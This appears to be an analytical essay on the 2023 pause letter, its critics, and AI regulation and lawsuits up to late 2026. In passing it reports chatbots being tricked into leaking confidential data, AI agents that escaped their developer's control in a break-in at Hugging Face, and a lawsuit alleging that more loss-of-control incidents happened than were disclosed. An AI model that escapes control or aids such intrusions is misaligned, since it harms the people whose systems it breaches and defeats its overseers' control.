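The letter opens by stating that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. It cites twelve works in support, including Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, objected to the letter on March 31. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, urges regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms the four considered most pressing: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression,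 and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Critics whose research the letter cited wanted a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models. They said people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies should be accountable for what their products produce. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

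The four also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which they said encourages people to trust chatbots too much and to hold machines responsible for what companies do. The phrase assumes something that was in dispute, and the letter would have been better without it. But none of the seven measures depends on it, and one of them, liability, would make people and companies pay for the harm. Both sides blamed the speed of development on a race, which the letter called "out-of-control" and the four critics said was driven by profit.

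Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that citing people means claiming only that they endorse that particular sentence, not the whole letter. This defence doesn't work for *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and the paper denies that language models have it. The paper does support the weaker claim that large language models can harm society.

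Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the letter cited, had a different complaint. Dori-Hacohen had co-written a paper on how current AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change, and told Reuters that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to do this. This is a reason not to wait for superhuman AI before worrying about catastrophe, so it hardly supports dismissing that worry altogether.

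In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres blames the letter's supporters for the situation they were warning about. In Torres's account, believers in a vast human future promoted general AI as a saviour, billionaires paid for it, and the believers then became alarmed at how fast it was coming. This history may be fair, but it doesn't show that the supporters' warnings were wrong.

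### Three speculative harms and three real ones

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, made the most detailed case against the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they argued that the letter focused on a speculative version of each and ignored the version already hurting people.

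On misinformation, the letter asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that getting propaganda to readers is harder than writing it. They were more worried about people relying on chatbots that produce plausible statements without regard to truth. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles, and later found errors in 41.

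The letter asked whether we should automate away all the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI was more likely to move power from workers to companies. Developers of image generators had used artists' work without payment or credit, and people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. A pause would not help either group. Among other remedies, they suggested taxing AI companies and spending the money on the arts.

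On safety, the letter asked about losing control of civilization, while Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to security. Users had already tricked nearly every chatbot into revealing confidential details. Once companies connected chatbots to email and other services, attackers might use them to steal personal data, shut systems down or spread worms (programs that copy themselves between computers).

The labels "speculative" and "real" fit the first two pairs better than the third. CNET's errors and the filtering wages were facts. In the third pair, the leaks were also facts, but the hacked assistants and the worms were still predictions in March 2023. They were reasonable predictions based on weaknesses in existing models, so the dispute over safety was partly about which predictions deserved attention.

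Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the letter proposed the wrong kind of policy. In their view, it tried to contain AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, although language models were getting cheaper and many people knew how to build them. A 4-gigabyte model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical tool.

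### What counts as more powerful than GPT-4

Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that total training computation is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover training runs above some threshold.

This was a workable answer for six months, but OpenAI had not published how much computation it used for GPT-4. The Institute later relied on an outside estimate of about eight times the computation used for the next largest model. Unless OpenAI disclosed the number, a limit set at GPT-4's level would have depended on a guess. The transparency that Mitchell and the other authors wanted would have made the pause easier to enforce.

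A fixed limit on computation also becomes less useful over time. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a system at the original limit with an eighth of the computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or test what systems can do.

The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 makes a more basic objection, that counting computation places the danger in the trained model and overlooks the taking of creative work and the exploitation of workers who clean up the output. That is true, but a threshold can only decide which systems get extra scrutiny. Separate laws can address the other harms, just as countries have laws against both speeding and drunk driving.

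The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell) objected to the letter's view of GPT-4 for another reason. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she agreed that developers should make systems safer and more transparent, but declined to sign. The letter said that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and one of its two sources was a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Only the two companies had access to the version of GPT-4 that the researchers tested, so nobody else could repeat the experiments. That made the paper weak evidence for such a broad claim, regardless of what later models could do.

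### The Institute's reply and its policy paper

The FAQ appeared on March 31, the same day as the statement from the parrots authors. In it, the Institute said it was "absolutely not" unconcerned about present harms, such as discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, and damage to workers and the environment. It said that people could work on both present and future harms. The Institute had already supported the EU's AI Act and proposed AI Liability Directive, a voluntary US framework for managing AI risks, and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI.

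On April 12, three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) set out seven recommendations in much more detail. They differ slightly from the letter's seven because the paper treats leaked models and AI-generated content as separate subjects and has no recommendation on institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

Several of its proposals deal with ordinary harms. It uses the example of a credit-scoring system that discriminates against ethnic groups to show why some AI needs independent audits. It calls for national agencies to record incidents such as facial recognition leading police to arrest an innocent person. It also warns that a company could design a chatbot to favour a certain airline when somebody asks it to book a flight, and recommends a legal duty to put the user's interests first.

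The table compares the letter's measures with the details in the paper and the closest demand or objection from critics.

| Measure in the letter | Detail in the April paper | Closest response from critics |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulators | National agencies that assess effects on people's rights and record incidents | Narayanan and Kapoor wanted product safety and consumer protection, suited to each use |
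| Tracking of powerful systems and computing power | Risk assessment before a developer gets large amounts of computing power | Narayanan and Kapoor expected containment to fail |
| Provenance and watermarking | Standards for labelling content, and disclosure when people talk to a chatbot | The parrots authors agreed |
| Auditing and certification | Compulsory independent audits before release | Partly meets the demand for accountability |
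| Liability | Developers of general-purpose AI pay for harm even without proof of negligence | Close to the parrots authors' demand that companies answer for their products |
| Public money for safety research | At least 25% of resources at any new national AI labs | Melanie Mitchell wanted public support for research into how models work |
| Institutions to cope with disruption | No separate recommendation | The parrots authors rejected the idea that society must adapt to what companies build |
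| None | None | Publish training data and model designs |
| None | None | Protect data workers from exploitation |
| None | None | Compensate artists |

Oddly, the paper doesn't call for companies to publish their training data, even though its first page quotes Catelijne Muller, who advises the EU on AI, worrying that outsiders don't know what these systems learn from. Independent auditors might find out, but the recommendations wouldn't require companies to tell the public.

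### Present harms, concrete rules and priorities

Critics who say the letter ignored the real problems may mean that it left out present harms, left out concrete regulation, or ranked the problems in the wrong order.

Critics are partly right that the letter ignored present harms. It mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and it asks developers to make "today's" systems more accurate and transparent, but it does not mention discrimination, low-paid data workers or the use of artists' work. The Institute acknowledged discrimination and harm to workers in an FAQ within days. That weakens the charge of indifference, though far fewer people read an FAQ than a famous letter.

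The seven measures could have addressed some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples. A label would have told CNET's readers that a machine had drafted the advice, and liability rules might have helped anyone who lost money by following it. Audits might catch an assistant that leaks personal data. None of the measures would have raised the pay of the people who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT, though politicians could have acted on that. *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) reports that members of Congress wrote to nine companies about underpaid data workers in September 2023.

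The letter lists seven measures, so the charge that it left out concrete regulation is wrong. The April paper explains how most of them could work. One criticism at the time was that the letter encouraged regulation too much. The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* warned that fears about the distant future were helping to rush a Canadian AI bill into law before the government had consulted the people the bill would affect.

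The letter and its critics' proposals were both short on detail. The letter listed all seven of its measures in a single sentence. The critics' "product safety and consumer protection" is a broad category, and much depends on what a regulator would test. Disclosure of training data is more specific, but it isn't simple to enforce. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points to a gap between what the rules make companies disclose and the means of checking that the disclosures are accurate. Margaret Mitchell later gave a fuller account of what regulation should cover in US Senate testimony, *Oversight of AI* (2024), which made policy suggestions on measuring data and models, due diligence and transparency.

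The letter gives priority to future systems, since its title and its most urgent demand concern systems that nobody had trained yet. We can't tell from its text whether this was a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor called the concern "fever dreams about AGI", and if they were right, ranking it first was wrong, so the sixth premise depends on the earlier ones. But the mathematical proofs and runaway agents of 2026 have made powerful systems much harder to dismiss as a fantasy.

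Someone can also take the danger seriously and still put present harms first, because those harms are certain and their victims are alive now. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring such harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". This argument doesn't depend on any view about what language models can become. In Scientific American in August 2023, Hanna and Bender combined it with doubt about the danger itself, arguing that policy should concentrate on real harms and not imagined ones. The two arguments are stronger when made separately, since the case for paying data workers properly is just as strong if the feared future turns out to be possible.

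Many people have supported action on both AI's present harms and its possible future threats. FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, published a statement in 2023 calling for policy based on research into AI's harms. Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor signed it, and so did at least six people who had signed the pause letter, including the AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Roman Yampolskiy. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. Whether attention to one reduced action on the other depends on what governments did next.

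### What Narayanan and Kapoor got right

Narayanan and Kapoor made several forecasts in their reply to the letter, and their record is mixed. They were right that nobody could contain small language models. Researchers now routinely download models such as Qwen2.5-7B and train them further. But the letter covered only systems beyond GPT-4, which the Institute said very few developers could build. The most striking results of 2026 did come from a few companies, often from models they had not released.

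Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that making models bigger was no longer the main source of progress, and that work had shifted to connecting models with one another and with outside tools. This was perceptive in March 2023, since tool use later turned chatbots into agents. They did not mention reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which has been at least as important. Developers also kept training more powerful models, so the letter's focus on large training runs was not obsolete.

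The critics' remark that exams designed for humans reveal little about usefulness at work has held up fairly well. Naam, for example, recently found a gap between agents' benchmark results and their performance on ordinary office tasks. The critics' broader suggestion that the letter was exaggerating was fair for what it said about GPT-4, but has aged badly. Within four years, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

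Their forecast that companies would lock models down even more has only partly come true. OpenAI and Anthropic keep some of their strongest models to themselves, but other developers publish their models and detailed accounts of how they trained them. It is hard to blame the letter for the secrecy, because companies have commercial reasons to protect expensive models. The claim about propaganda is even harder to assess. If distribution is the bottleneck, we should see many more fakes but little change in what people believe, and changes in belief are hard to measure.

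The critics were right that connecting language models to real systems would make security failures more damaging. But the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit their division between real security risks and speculative loss of control, because it was both a security failure and a loss of control.

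## What was regulated afterwards, and whether talk of catastrophe got in the way

If the distraction claim is right, more talk of AI catastrophe makes people worry less about the harm AI already does, and governments do less about it, than they otherwise would. Talk of catastrophe has certainly increased since early 2023, so we can look at what people and governments did afterwards, but nobody can observe the same years without the warnings. Even if governments passed many laws against present harms, they might have passed more had there been no warnings.

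*Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The committee thought catastrophe less likely than cyberattacks or disinformation, but did not rule it out.

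### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim on the public, with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

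Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

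The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points. It should have fallen if the distraction claim were true of these readers. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people more willing to believe other bad things about it.

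The second experiment did produce one contrary result. People who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and testing that many at the usual 5% standard would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the 5% standard (P = 0.051).

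The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points on the same question, too small to distinguish from zero. Its figures imply that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction among American readers is therefore unlikely, but the experiment included nobody from Britain, whereas half of the second experiment's sample was British.

The experiments show much less about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with limited time has to choose which bill to hear. Foundations have to make similar choices about what to fund, and newspapers about what to put on the front page. Participants also gave their ratings after reading only five headlines, whereas the distraction claim is about years of coverage, which the control group had also been exposed to.

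The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore calls the question contested. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. That could be true even if headlines did not distract readers.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. If they are right, such warnings are a poor way to win support for any kind of AI regulation, but they are also unlikely to have taken much public energy away from other causes.

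### Laws, rulings and lawsuits since 2023

The legal record is better evidence about institutions. The table sorts the main measures by the danger they address, though some could reasonably be sorted differently.

| Measure | Main concern | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Present harms | Eight bans in force since February 2025, with a ninth from December 2026 |
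| EU AI Act: transparency | Present harms | Mostly in force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring | Present harms | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Both | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophe | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Takes effect in January 2027 |
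| Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophe | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord with six AI companies | Catastrophe | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | Present harms | Final approval in July 2026 |
| Third Circuit ruling on training data | Present harms | Decided in September 2026 |
| Suits by at least eight other states against OpenAI | Present harms | Pending |
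| California's suit against OpenAI | Both | Filed in November 2026 |

The simplest version of the prediction is wrong, because action on present harms clearly continued. A subtler version might still be true if fear of catastrophe caused the delays and gaps.

### Why Europe postponed its rules on hiring

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. The European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Transparency duties have applied since August 2026 to products that talk to users, generate media or assess people's emotions, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

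The Act also covers general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of very large-scale harm. By default, this duty applies to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Future of Life Institute had suggested the same kind of threshold for a pause.

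In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act, postponing the rules for most high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the affected areas, including employment, education, access to essential services, policing and migration. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices has until August 2028 to comply. But the powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026).

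Europe delayed its protection against unfair hiring software but kept to its timetable for the most powerful models. That seems to fit the distraction claim, but the stated reasons were different. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recalls that politicians talked about simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. White & Case adds that many of the technical standards and guidelines that businesses need were still unfinished. These are complaints about the burden of regulation, and a company could make them just as easily about rules on catastrophic risk.

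The amendment also added the ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time. But the delay will matter to people whom badly designed programs turn down for jobs before December 2027.

### American states and the federal government

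The best-known American laws on advanced AI are about catastrophe. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's version covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

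Attention to catastrophic risk did not keep California's legislators from addressing other harms in the same session. Two weeks after the governor signed SB 53 in autumn 2025, he signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to take precautions against suicide and protect children.

A greater threat to both kinds of law has been the effort to stop states from regulating AI at all. In November 2025, Congress was considering a provision to override state AI laws. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it, emphasizing the risks to children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly fought a similar attempt earlier that year, so people worried about chatbots and children and people worried about superintelligence were both opposing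 efforts to block state laws.

Laws against present harms and laws against catastrophe could still come into conflict. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects any federal law that would override state rules on the most powerful models, but is open to overriding state laws on content labels, deepfakes and child safety. If Congress made that trade, it would give up laws against present harms to protect laws against catastrophe. This is the most plausible way for the distraction claim to come true, and it would need no change in public opinion. Amodei's own proposal would leave the states more power, because he wants any federal law to set a minimum that they can exceed in most areas.

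The White House has mostly relied on promises. An administration preoccupied with catastrophe would presumably have demanded more. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

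### What the states are suing OpenAI for

Most of the states' lawsuits against OpenAI concern present harms. Florida accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November 2026, at least eight states were suing (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). They say that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

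California's suit is about the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had joined the letter about state laws a year earlier, argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices and is a public nuisance. One of the main allegations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

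California is using its Unfair Competition Law, an old consumer protection law that prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices, against a company whose agents escaped its control. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred consumer protection to containment, but the law can evidently serve both purposes.

It may not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The suit asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The suit also seeks restitution, orders to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from those practices, which could cost far more.

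### What the letter's critics are still waiting for

The researchers who criticised the pause letter in 2023 have got some of what they wanted. Europe now requires labels on much synthetic media. The AI Act and California's AB 2013 make developers publish summaries of their training data, though the critics wanted much fuller documentation. Europe has gone backwards on liability, since the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

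Artists and writers have won money, but no general right to be paid when AI companies train on their work. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement pays authors and publishers about $3,000 a book because the company had used pirated copies. It does not establish that a company must pay to train on a book it has bought. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that two California judges found in 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use (copying that needs no permission), although one said such copying would often be illegal.

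In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so artists whose pictures trained an image generator can't rely on the ruling.

Regulation has done the least for data workers. None of the measures in the table regulates what AI companies or their contractors pay people to label data and filter toxic text. The AI Act does list software for recruiting and managing workers among its high-risk uses, but those rules address how employers use AI rather than what data workers are paid. They are also among the rules that Europe postponed.

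It is hard to blame this on talk of catastrophe. Many data workers live in countries such as Kenya and work for contractors, and they can't vote for the politicians who regulate the AI companies. People who sew clothes for foreign brands had much the same difficulty long before the open letters about superintelligence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the usual talk of immediate harms also doesn't capture what AI may do to poorer countries. If so, shifting attention from extinction to present harms would not necessarily bring more attention to these workers.

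### Whether alarm is good for business

Some critics go further and say that alarm about AI helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so advertises it. Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in 2026.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps. Talk of existential risk has to increase hype and investment, and the hype then has to distract people from present harms. According to the paper, the first step is doubtful because there is a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the resulting progress made people worry. The dates support this explanation, since Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter.

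The paper also gives reasons to doubt that companies talk about extinction to distract from immediate harms. The companies' recent statements show plenty of concern about those harms, which can damage their brands. The paper cites agreements at OpenAI that restricted discussion of all kinds of harm.

Companies have often fought bills that grew out of these fears. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe, and the governor vetoed it. Warnings can also be used as evidence. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint mentions OpenAI's own research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

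A company can welcome vague talk about its immense power and still resist every specific law, so the two observations are compatible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that executives who oppose regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. The September accord at the White House fits that description fairly well. New York's revenue threshold exempts small competitors, so the law there doesn't fit another suspicion, that large companies want rules only they can afford to follow.

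### What became of pausing

No major developer paused in 2023. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which went further than the pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research, so that the world has the option. This is a more modest request than the call to slow down described in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories reasoned that competition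 discourages any company or country from slowing down by itself.

Anthropic then acted on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the November 30 announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

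In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and the benefits of AI are great. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. He also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve its successors.

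*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. Delaying the pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the run can presumably start with better methods.

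The waiting period has a larger effect. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, the model predicts that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in place. All these figures are medians of wide ranges, and they come from a group that expects AI to speed up its own development dramatically, so anyone who doubts that has little reason to trust the figures.

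Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may set Anthropic back substantially, even if it hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive. Lifland wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. That would take a great deal of political attention, while Anthropic's delay took almost none because no government had to impose it.
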